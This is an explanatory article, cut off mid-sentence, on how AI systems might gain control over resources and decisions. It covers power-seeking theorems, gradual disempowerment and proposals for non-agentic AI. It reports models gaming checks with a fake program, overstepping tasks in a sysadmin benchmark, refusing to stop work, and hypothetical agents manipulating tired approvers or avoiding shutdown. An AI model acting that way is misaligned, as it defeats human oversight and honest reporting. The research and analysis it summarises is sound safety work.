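# How to keep AI systems from accumulating control over resources and decisions

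## Control, resources and decision rights

AI systems now trade shares, score loan applications, plan delivery routes, and write and run software, often with little human involvement. AI safety researchers worry that over the coming decades these systems could come to control much of the world's money, computing power and decision-making. A system might gain this control for itself because it helps with whatever the system is trying to do. Or people might hand it over, one task at a time, because those who delegate to AI do better than those who refuse.

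Some proposed countermeasures change the AI systems themselves or their goals. Others cap the money and computing power a system may use, stop it from owning property, reserve certain decisions for people, or set up inspections. Still others try to preserve people's own economic and political influence, so that someone can still object. Comparing these measures requires a few terms that writers on the subject often use loosely.

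### Agents, resources and power

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a financial analyst agent that queries a database, fetches market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. A language model chooses these steps and their order during the task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes what an agent can do from how far its designers let it run without a person. A program that can only use a calculator but runs unattended all day has a great deal of autonomy, while a far more capable agent that must ask before every step has almost none. Developers therefore choose how much autonomy an agent has, and several of the countermeasures work by giving it less.

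Resources are things an agent can use for many different ends, such as money, computing power, energy, data, passwords and other access credentials, and legal rights. A company credit card is a resource whether an employee or an AI travel-booking agent holds it, because it can pay for server time or somebody's labour as well as flights. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever one's goal. A caretaker with the master keys to a building has some power, because the same keys can let in a plumber or lock out a tenant. Resources usually bring power, but not always. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a farmer who stays hungry after a great harvest because he cannot cook.

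A decision right is a recognised authority to make, veto or reverse a certain kind of decision. A patient who can refuse an operation holds a veto, however much more the surgeon knows. (Whether the holder of a right in fact determines the outcome is another matter.)

Oversight means arrangements by which people can see what a system does, judge it and change it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital tool that searches head scans for bleeding. A radiologist uses the tool's warnings to reach a diagnosis. Oversight comes from a senior radiologist, who audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer, who watches for drift in the tool's performance. In this account, oversight is deliberate, involves both monitoring and intervening, and is effective only to the extent that it makes harm rarer or milder. Badly designed oversight can be worse than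 none, because it creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

### What it means to be in control

Most definitions of "loss of control" are about the AI system. For example, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines it as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Chin and colleagues define control in terms of people. They propose that people are in control when they can choose goals they have a realistic chance of reaching and then reliably reach them, or "set and get goals" for short. Outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, do not count as being under anyone's control.

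On this account, being in control requires four things. A parcel company, for example, must be able to set goals and replace those that fail, such as by sending goods another way when snow closes a road. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to cope with the conditions it faces, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks it. Finally, the goals of the company's parts must fit its own. A driver who steals the truck and its cargo is in control of his own goals, but the company has lost control of its deliveries.

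The company can control whether deliveries arrive on time without steering the trucks. Chin and colleagues define control using a function *f*(*g*, *s*), where *g* is a goal and *s* is a system, meaning whatever someone uses to pursue the goal. The function gives "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it. Someone is in control of goal *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for some system *s* available to them. By this definition, the company can be in control of on-time delivery without being in control of which lane a driver uses on the motorway. A claim about control therefore has to specify who has it and at what level. Delegating a task does not by itself mean losing control, but giving drivers more latitude to deal with trouble on the road also makes it easier for them to work against the company.

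So people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, for example, become less able to decide cases well, even though the judges are still human.

Under this definition, people whose options have shrunk can still pass the test by wanting less. If AI systems ran most of the economy and people pursued only the small goals still open to them, *f* would still return "yes". Chin and colleagues count the loss of a whole domain of goals as a partial loss of control, but the formal test does not detect it. Philosophers' work on power supplies a separate measure of how much people are still able to do.

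### Domination, incapacitation, disenfranchisement

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power to AI. Domination is illegitimate power *over* others, meaning the ability to get people to do what they would not otherwise do. A good basketball coach has power over a team without disempowering anyone, but illegitimate power is domination and, on one view, remains so even if the holder never uses it. Incapacitation is losing the power *to* do things, above all to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

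These can occur separately. A wealthy AI system that directed people's labour by paying good wages might arguably dominate them even if their daily lives went well or improved. Bales also imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources and flourishing there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Those humans would not be hungry or bullied, but they would have no say in most of what happened. A policy such as a guaranteed income might therefore prevent incapacitation but do nothing about disenfranchisement.

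A gain for AI also doesn't have to mean a loss for people. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich while everyone else grows healthier, and an AI system could gain the power to do things in the same way. People lose out when the system takes scarce resources, or when it uses its new abilities to control people or reshape the world in ways that are bad for them. Bales thinks the most radical outcomes depend on strong and still speculative assumptions about how capable and ambitious AI systems will be, and guesses that they will not seek power insatiably. Those doubts are about systems that seize power, and they apply less to the possibility that people give it to them.

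### Takeover, handover and human power grabs

Uuk and colleagues adopt a distinction from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. In *active* loss of control, a system gets round or opposes human oversight. The driver is instrumental pressure, which is the reason a system's own goals give it for gaining or keeping power. (Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals all supply such a reason.) In *passive* loss of control, people delegate important decisions because competitors do so or because they trust the results, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The driver is delegation pressure, which is the reason people, firms and states have for handing over tasks when rivals gain by doing so. Many such small steps could add up to what is called gradual disempowerment.

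A single decision to hand work to AI can often be reversed. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and cut back sharply on hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could reverse course because it could still find people who knew how to do the job. This would be harder for a whole economy that had let such skills lapse.

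Loss of control also comes in degrees. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises three bands used by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In deviation, the harm stays below the level of a national crisis. In bounded loss of control, the damage is severe and hard but not impossible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The scale suits sudden incidents better than a slow handover of control, in which each step might be too minor to count even as deviation.

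A small group of people could also use AI to seize power. The AI may then be doing exactly what its operators want, so a remedy for AI takeover can make this danger worse. A system that reliably obeys its operators is less likely to take over, but it is also more useful to a would-be dictator. Such a regime would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, since a human would still be shaping civilisation. The countermeasures examined here address AI systems taking control and people handing it to them. Some, such as caps on computing power, may also hinder a human power grab, but they should not be judged by whether they do.

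### A fund whose owners approve every trade

Some arrangements are hard to classify. In an investment fund where an AI proposes every trade and nothing goes through until the human owners click "approve", the owners legally hold both the money and the decision right, but it is unclear whether the AI has accumulated any control.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would call the owners' approval a gate, because no trade happens without it. If trades went ahead unless an owner stepped in, the owners would hold a switch instead. On their account, someone who must approve every decision but does so without real judgement is part of the process and not an overseer of it, even though a gate sounds like the stronger safeguard. Effective oversight requires an ability to assess decisions at least partly independently of the system. Owners who study company accounts themselves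 have that ability, but those who see only the AI's forecasts and risk scores are relying on the system they are meant to check. The EU's Court of Justice has already had to consider where in a process a decision is really made. In the *SCHUFA* case, as Baum and Laux note, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. The 97% figure is only limited evidence of such fatigue, because most of the requests are probably routine and should usually be approved, and because Anthropic published the figure while arguing for a mode that lets the agent skip such requests.

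A case from South Korea is more telling because the approvals failed. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with an AI-generated slogan that many Koreans read as mockery of the democracy movement. Chin and colleagues write that seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, nobody raised the historical associations, and staff reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

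Whether the fund's owners are still in control depends on facts we cannot learn from seeing them press the approval button. If they cannot assess individual trades but set the fund's mandate, have outsiders check the returns, and could dismiss the AI next month, they are in the shepherd's position and still in control at the level they care about. But they have handed control to the AI if they approve every trade because clients would otherwise leave for faster funds, and nobody on the staff could run the portfolio any more.

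AI systems could also take control themselves. Bales contrasts a trading system whose goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute with a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible. The second has a reason to increase the capital it manages, and it might learn to word and time its proposals so that tired owners approve them without much scrutiny. Feng and colleagues raise this concern about agents whose users only approve proposals. They add that an agent that needs only a simple approval to start earning revenue is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

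All of these funds could produce the same approval log. One could tell them apart by slipping in trades that break the mandate and counting how many the owners stop, or by working out what it would cost the owners to refuse every trade for a month.

### Four questions for any countermeasure

The fund suggests what to ask of a safeguard before relying on it:

1. Which pressure does it act on: instrumental pressure, delegation pressure, or both?
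2. What must be true of the system for it to work?
3. Who must enforce it, and at what cost to them?
4. Does it still work when systems outperform their overseers, or when rivals do not adopt it?

The approval rule makes it harder for a system to acquire more capital, but it doesn't change the system's reasons for seeking it or reduce delegation pressure. The rule works only if the AI describes its trades honestly and does not split a large move into many harmless-looking ones. The owners have to enforce the rule on themselves, and it takes staff time and causes them to miss opportunities. This is a small example of what researchers call a safety tax, the performance or profit given up to make a system safer.

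The last question is the hardest for the rule. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of what is going on, self-control, and fitting intentions. The button gives the owners the power to change the outcome. But as the AI's reasoning surpasses theirs, they no longer know enough about what is going on, and long runs of good results make them less willing to look closely. A competing fund that lets its AI trade without asking can also act on the same opportunity before the owners have opened the proposal.

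## Why AI systems would gain control by default

There are two separate arguments that AI systems will gain control "by default", meaning unless someone takes steps to prevent it. The first is based on instrumental pressure, which an AI acts on if, for example, it learns to send its proposals when a fund's owners are tired. The second is based on delegation pressure, which the owners face if a rival fund lets its AI trade without asking. Philosophers and social scientists have disputed most of the premises of these arguments.

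### Why different goals might all favour power

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to protect themselves, keep their current goals and gather resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) explains them using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It predicts fewer paperclips if someone destroys it or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It could also make more paperclips with more metal and energy. The same reasoning applies to many other goals.

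Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises his list of convergent means as survival, keeping one's goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Later writers added keeping one's options open. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that most of these are forms of power or ways of getting it. An agent has to exist to bring anything about, and money and information increase what it can do.

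The thesis is one step in a longer argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith before criticising it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI agents powerful enough to matter.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build agents with the goals we want than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy.
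4. Some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss would be an existential catastrophe.

Companies already sell AI agents, so the remaining dispute about the first premise is how capable these agents will become. Some philosophers reject the last premise, for example because they doubt that adding future lives makes the world better. Others, like Bales, question which kinds of power people would lose. Most of the debate is about whether agents would have the wrong goals and seek power as a result. Instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with most goals, supports both claims. If it is true, an agent with the wrong goals probably has a reason to seek power, and designers will struggle to find useful goals that power doesn't help achieve.

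The argument also depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have more or less any final goal. Some early critics denied this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares quote one who held that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", because cooperation and trade are also useful for many goals. Others expected resources to be so plentiful that a powerful AI would leave people alone.

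Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions, where an agent can take resources from one region and use them in another. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in the region where people live. If it can take resources from there without a lasting net loss, as when solar panels generate as much energy as it took to make them, it never does worse by taking them, and it does better whenever it has a use for them. It trades with people only while trade yields more than force. So an agent that is indifferent to people can still harm them. But this result follows quite directly from the assumption that extra resources never leave the agent worse off, and the model does not show how often force would yield more than trade.

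### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a result about options in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a reward to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time, and a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

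They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, *R* is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

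Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms and cannot come back from either. The room on the left offers certain possibilities, and the room on the right offers the same ones plus one more. Every reward function that makes left the better choice has a partner that makes right the better choice, which we get by swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their counterparts on the right. Going right is therefore optimal for at least half of the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. This is what "tend to" means in the paper's title.

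A related theorem shows that avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, a player who dies at once ends up in a single "game over" state, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive therefore tends to be optimal, even though most of the reward functions considered look nothing like the game's scoring. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, quantified this in a toy environment with four states where an agent could settle, one of them shutdown. They showed that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the ways to shuffle rewards among the states. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

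The original theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, sees its whole environment, and faces options that match each other exactly. Real environments are messier, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and found similar tendencies in many "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that can be directed toward different outcomes by changing their settings. More seriously, the theorem counts every shuffling of the rewards equally, although designers do not choose rewards by shuffling, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

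### Three outcomes and the price of power

Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on rewards adding up over time. His agents may have any preferences over final outcomes and choose the option with the highest expected utility (the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities). An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random without favouring any outcome in advance.

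If one position offers everything another offers and more, a random agent is provably more likely to choose it. If the better position widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, almost every agent strictly prefers it. More money might do this, if it raises the chance of success at whatever the agent attempts. Survival usually counts as well, because a surviving agent can typically get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

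A small example shows how strong the pressure is. Suppose one option keeps outcomes A, B and C open, another leads only to A, and an agent's utility for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The first option is strictly better for the two-thirds of agents whose favourite outcome is B or C, and the remaining third are indifferent.

Now suppose that keeping the options open costs *k* units of utility, because it takes effort or risks a fight. An agent will pay only if the better of B and C beats A by more than *k*. If A is worth *a*, the chance that neither B nor C does so is (*a* + *k*)². Averaging over the possible values of *a* gives the share of agents who still choose the open option:

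(1 − *k*) − (1 − *k*³) / 3

The same calculation works for an option that keeps ten outcomes open.

| Cost of keeping options open | Share who pay for three outcomes | Share who pay for ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 16% |

If agents must give up more value to gain power (a larger *k*), fewer of them seek it, but some still do. Having more options increases the share that seek it, but the share can never exceed 1 − *k*, because an agent that already values A at more than 1 − *k* has too little left to gain. Risk also reduces the share. If an attempt to keep all three outcomes open succeeds with probability *p* and failure is worth nothing, the share of agents that try is two-thirds of *p*. That is 33% when *p* is 50%, and about 7% when *p* is 10%.

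These percentages depend on drawing utilities evenly between 0 and 1. Tarsney shows that without some such assumption, no ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will choose in every case. For example, with three outcomes again, an agent might choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and gets even odds between the other two. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 60%, which leaves the others at 20% each. An agent that likes two of the outcomes prefers the first position, because ruling out the third guarantees it something it likes, while the second position gives it only an 80% chance. An agent that likes just one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%, so neither position is more powerful for both agents.

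Most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, so instrumental convergence often predicts little. Tarsney thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would find such power attractive unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a great deal to get it. Instrumental convergence is much less predictive where many actors hold each other in check and none can hope for that much power.

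An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would each go along with any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one agent's power depends at least partly on the others being unable to stop it.

### From useful to catastrophic

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from agents with random desires, but finds a shorter list of tendencies than Bostrom's. The agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve their desires, and that give them more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources or self-improvement. Even a preference for more choices need not threaten humanity, since a world without people has fewer agents to interact with.

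Gallow also warns against definitions that make the thesis trivial. If "power" means being able to get what you want without sacrifice, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results go further, because they imply that agents may make sacrifices and take risks to gain power. The two disagree less than it seems, because Tarsney moves from options to resources by assuming that money or computing power helps with any goal, and he admits that this is an idealisation.

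Thorstad objects that Carlsmith's argument conflates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help most people with their goals, yet most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An agent might likewise value power but value other things more. The argument needs the third claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first.

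For an AI to take over the world, its goals would have to be badly wrong, not just slightly off. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea probably wouldn't take over the world for it. People who argue that AI systems would gain control by default point to training failures, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that language models understand human instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

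This is weak evidence about what a model does during a task, because a model can know what its instructions mean and still go against them. In a test described below, a smaller OpenAI model could not build a piece of database software and instead made a fake program that returned the answers the checks expected.

Thorstad's objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues are stronger. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. The theorem would then imply that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If so, the danger is easy to avoid. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat counting sheep as much the same as being switched off, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. He also notes that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled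 versions of them. A kind passer-by is unlikely to attack an old woman crossing the road, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

Two narrower criticisms target other parts of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two accounts it examines supports Bostrom's alarming conclusions.

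The main disagreement is over how much the goals of real AI systems resemble random draws. Thorstad thinks that a system trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge is less likely to end up with badly wrong goals than the simple agents in the usual examples. Tarsney argues that a tendency most goals share is difficult to rule out before deployment, and that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He does not claim that real goals are random, and says he is unsure how hard it will be to train power-seeking out. The mathematics cannot settle the disagreement because the answer depends on what training does.

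### Seven models as system administrators

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested existing models for power-seeking. It had seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, run a Linux computer inside an isolated test environment. Each model worked through ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. It could finish every task without extra power, though having more might have been useful. For example, a model setting up remote login could also add its own key to the administrator's account, which would let it back in later.

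Each model was tested under four conditions: with a notice that its operators would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, with a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts, with both notices, and with neither. Ten runs per model in each condition made 2,800 tasks in total. A language model judged the results and flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking. Human reviewers then corrected its verdicts, confirming 40 of the 51.

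After correction, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the highest figure reflects confusion. Gemini could see the names of later tasks, and it sometimes guessed what they involved and started on them without instructions. The next highest rate was 1.54%, for GPT-5.2. The threat of termination did not raise the overall rate: before correction, it was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with neither message. The judge flagged all 40 runs of a separate test in which the prompt told a model to seek power, so it could at least recognise blatant cases. (Azarm and colleagues scored refusals to stop work separately, and in some models these were far more common.)

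The benchmark cannot show whether more capable agents would seek power when it was useful to them. Twenty-five turns leave little time for extra access to become useful, and an agent on a test server cannot gain anything close to the near-absolute power that Tarsney has in mind. The low rates of power-seeking could mean that the models had no interest in power, or that power was of little use in these tasks. The positive cases are also ambiguous, because the judge flagged any action that went beyond the task, even if the model's reasoning did not mention an advantage.

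The measurement also has problems. Reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge called harmless and assumed the rest were harmless too. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models under test. All the tasks involved Linux administration and came in the same order every time, and newer models have since overtaken those in the study. One result suggests that models might overstep more often in longer and harder work. When models needed 16 to 20 turns, they overstepped in 8.7% of tasks, compared with 1% when they needed five or fewer, although Gemini's confusion may explain part of the difference.

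### Institutions that stop needing people

People could lose control even if no AI system ever sought power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. A shop sells coffee because customers have money to spend, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output has gone to paying for labour for over a century.

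States depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on revenue from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing and administration would need its citizens even less. Oil states are only a partial guide to what full automation might do, because they still rely on human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

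AI would remove this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across almost all cognitive work, including the new jobs they would otherwise move to. People keep some leverage for as long as important work still needs them, so the speed of this change matters. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first as AI spreads and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not show that people were safe.

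Competition pushes companies and states to delegate decisions to AI. A company that checks every AI decision is slower than one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human planners may fall behind its rivals. Expectations can speed this up. If students and employers think that AI will soon do a job, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the AI more necessary. AI systems can gain control this way without anyone intending it, even if each system does exactly what its users ask.

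Kulveit and colleagues argue that a failing institution can influence the healthy ones that might otherwise correct it. The tobacco industry used its wealth to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI-driven companies could do the same. Fixing a problem in one institution can also shift it to another. If AI took most jobs and the state paid everyone an income, people would be less exposed to the market but more dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

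Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in what the economy or the state does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. The argument for the first is stronger, since the second also requires people's incomes and political protections to fail.

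### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' treat people as onlookers. In their account, almost every feedback loop makes the problem worse, but Jedlička expects some to counteract it. People act on what they believe is happening, as when rumours of a bank's collapse cause the run that ruins it. A widespread belief that AI is taking over could likewise provoke strikes, new laws or violence long before the takeover is complete. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in society that comes from anticipating advanced AI and changes how the technology develops.

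Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, US screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. The same technology could also lead to different outcomes in different countries, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies.

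This is a good objection to a smooth decline, but a weaker one to the conclusion. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that suppressing a revolt can entrench the existing order, and that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Strikes also work because employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, resistance has its best chance early, while the economy still runs on human work and the police are still human. Differences between countries help only if those that delegate less can keep up with those that delegate more or persuade them to slow down.

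### Where the arguments can be broken

Each argument needs several things to be true at once, and the proposed countermeasures try to make at least one of them false.

| What the argument needs | What could break it |
|---|---|
| **Instrumental pressure** | |
| The system acts in the world to pursue goals | Build systems that advise but do not act |
| More power would serve those goals | Give systems goals that a modest amount of resources can satisfy |
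| The system resists correction | Train systems to accept shutdown and changes to their goals |
| Power is within reach at an acceptable cost | Limit money, computing power and access, and restrict what AI systems may own |
| Nobody notices in time | Inspect systems and monitor what they do |
| **Delegation pressure** | |
| People are free to hand over important decisions | Reserve some decisions for people |
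| Those who delegate outcompete those who don't | Hold rivals to the same limits |
| People have influence only while others need their work | Give people income and political power that do not depend on their work |
| Resistance comes too late | Set limits early and keep them in force |

A measure that defeats one of these arguments may not defeat the other. An AI with no interest in power could still end up running a company whose owners had stopped paying attention. Delegation can also strengthen the instrumental pressure to hold power. A firm that gives an agent access to its bank account and passwords has made power much easier to gain, which means a lower *k* in the three-outcome example. The agent might then have a reason to keep that access, even if it would never have fought to get it.

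## Systems that advise but do not act

One proposal is to build AI that answers questions and leaves the acting to people. Without a bank account, passwords or a way to send email, such a system would have little power to hold on to. Earlier writers called this kind of system an oracle, and mostly asked how to contain a superintelligence that might already have its own goals. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to train a system that never develops goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world without trying to change it.

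### Intelligence, goals and means of acting

Bengio and colleagues say agency has three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Affordances are the actions a system can take. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent and want many things but has no affordances.

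They claim that an AI needs all three ingredients to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A highly intelligent system with no goals, for example, has no reason to use its abilities toward any particular end. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and act only by giving probabilities. Limiting both goals and actions provides a backup if one limit fails, which matters because an adviser still has some means of acting if its users follow its answers. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later overview of the project, claims more cautiously that removing one ingredient "substantially reduces" the risk.

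In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic objects that whether a model is an agent depends on how people use it. An AI trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a chess player as soon as someone played the moves it rated best. This seems right, because even a model with no goals may form an agent when combined with the software around it.

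### Training a system to explain what people say

Today's language models first learn to predict human writing, and developers then reward them for responses that people like or that complete a task. Bengio and colleagues think both stages can create goals nobody chose. Imitating people may copy human drives such as self-preservation, and training on rewards favours whatever behaviour scores well. Scientist AI would use much the same text and the same kind of neural network, but change how the data are presented and what the training rewards.

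Software would first rewrite the data so that each claim is attributed to a source. "The Earth is flat" would become "someone wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false. Only things like proofs, program outputs and direct measurements would count as plain facts. The model would then learn to explain these records. To explain why someone wrote that the Earth is flat, it would have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true and consider other causes, such as the writer's beliefs. Users could then ask whether a claim is true, not just what a person would say about it.

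Each answer is an average over competing theories:

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

*X* is the question, *Y* a possible answer, *D* the data and *T* a theory, and the sum runs over all theories. A theory gets more weight if it is short and fits the data well. Suppose two theories explain the known data on a new drug equally well, but one gives it a 20% chance of harming a patient and the other gives it no chance. If the theories have equal weight, the average is 10%. Ordinary training might settle on either theory, and a system that settled on the second would predict that the drug is safe. Since nobody can add up every theory, a neural network would approximate the sum, and Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power.

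The preference for short theories is also meant to keep out hidden agendas. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" would cut it by a factor of 1,024. This works only if the agenda adds length without improving the theory's predictions. Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

Finally, training may reward the model for explaining a fixed set of past data, but never for what happens after it answers. LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, calls this consequence invariance. An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts over the long run would have a reason to obtain more computing power or make the world easier to predict. In a May 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared a consequence-invariant model to a climate model, which gives the same forecast however people respond to it.

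Scientists could use the finished system to judge hypotheses and find the experiments that would most reduce their uncertainty. People would then run those experiments. The system could also act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Bengio and colleagues hope it will eventually help researchers design more advanced AI safely.

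### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched LawZero as a non-profit in June 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), its most substantial publication since then, makes a mathematical argument about how likely training is to accidentally produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even behind a guardrail. It considers harms that a single ordinary mistake is unlikely to cause. To cause such harm, the predictor would typically have to underestimate the danger in many related answers, in a coordinated way.

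Training favours accurate predictors, so the argument compares only predictors with similar training scores. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

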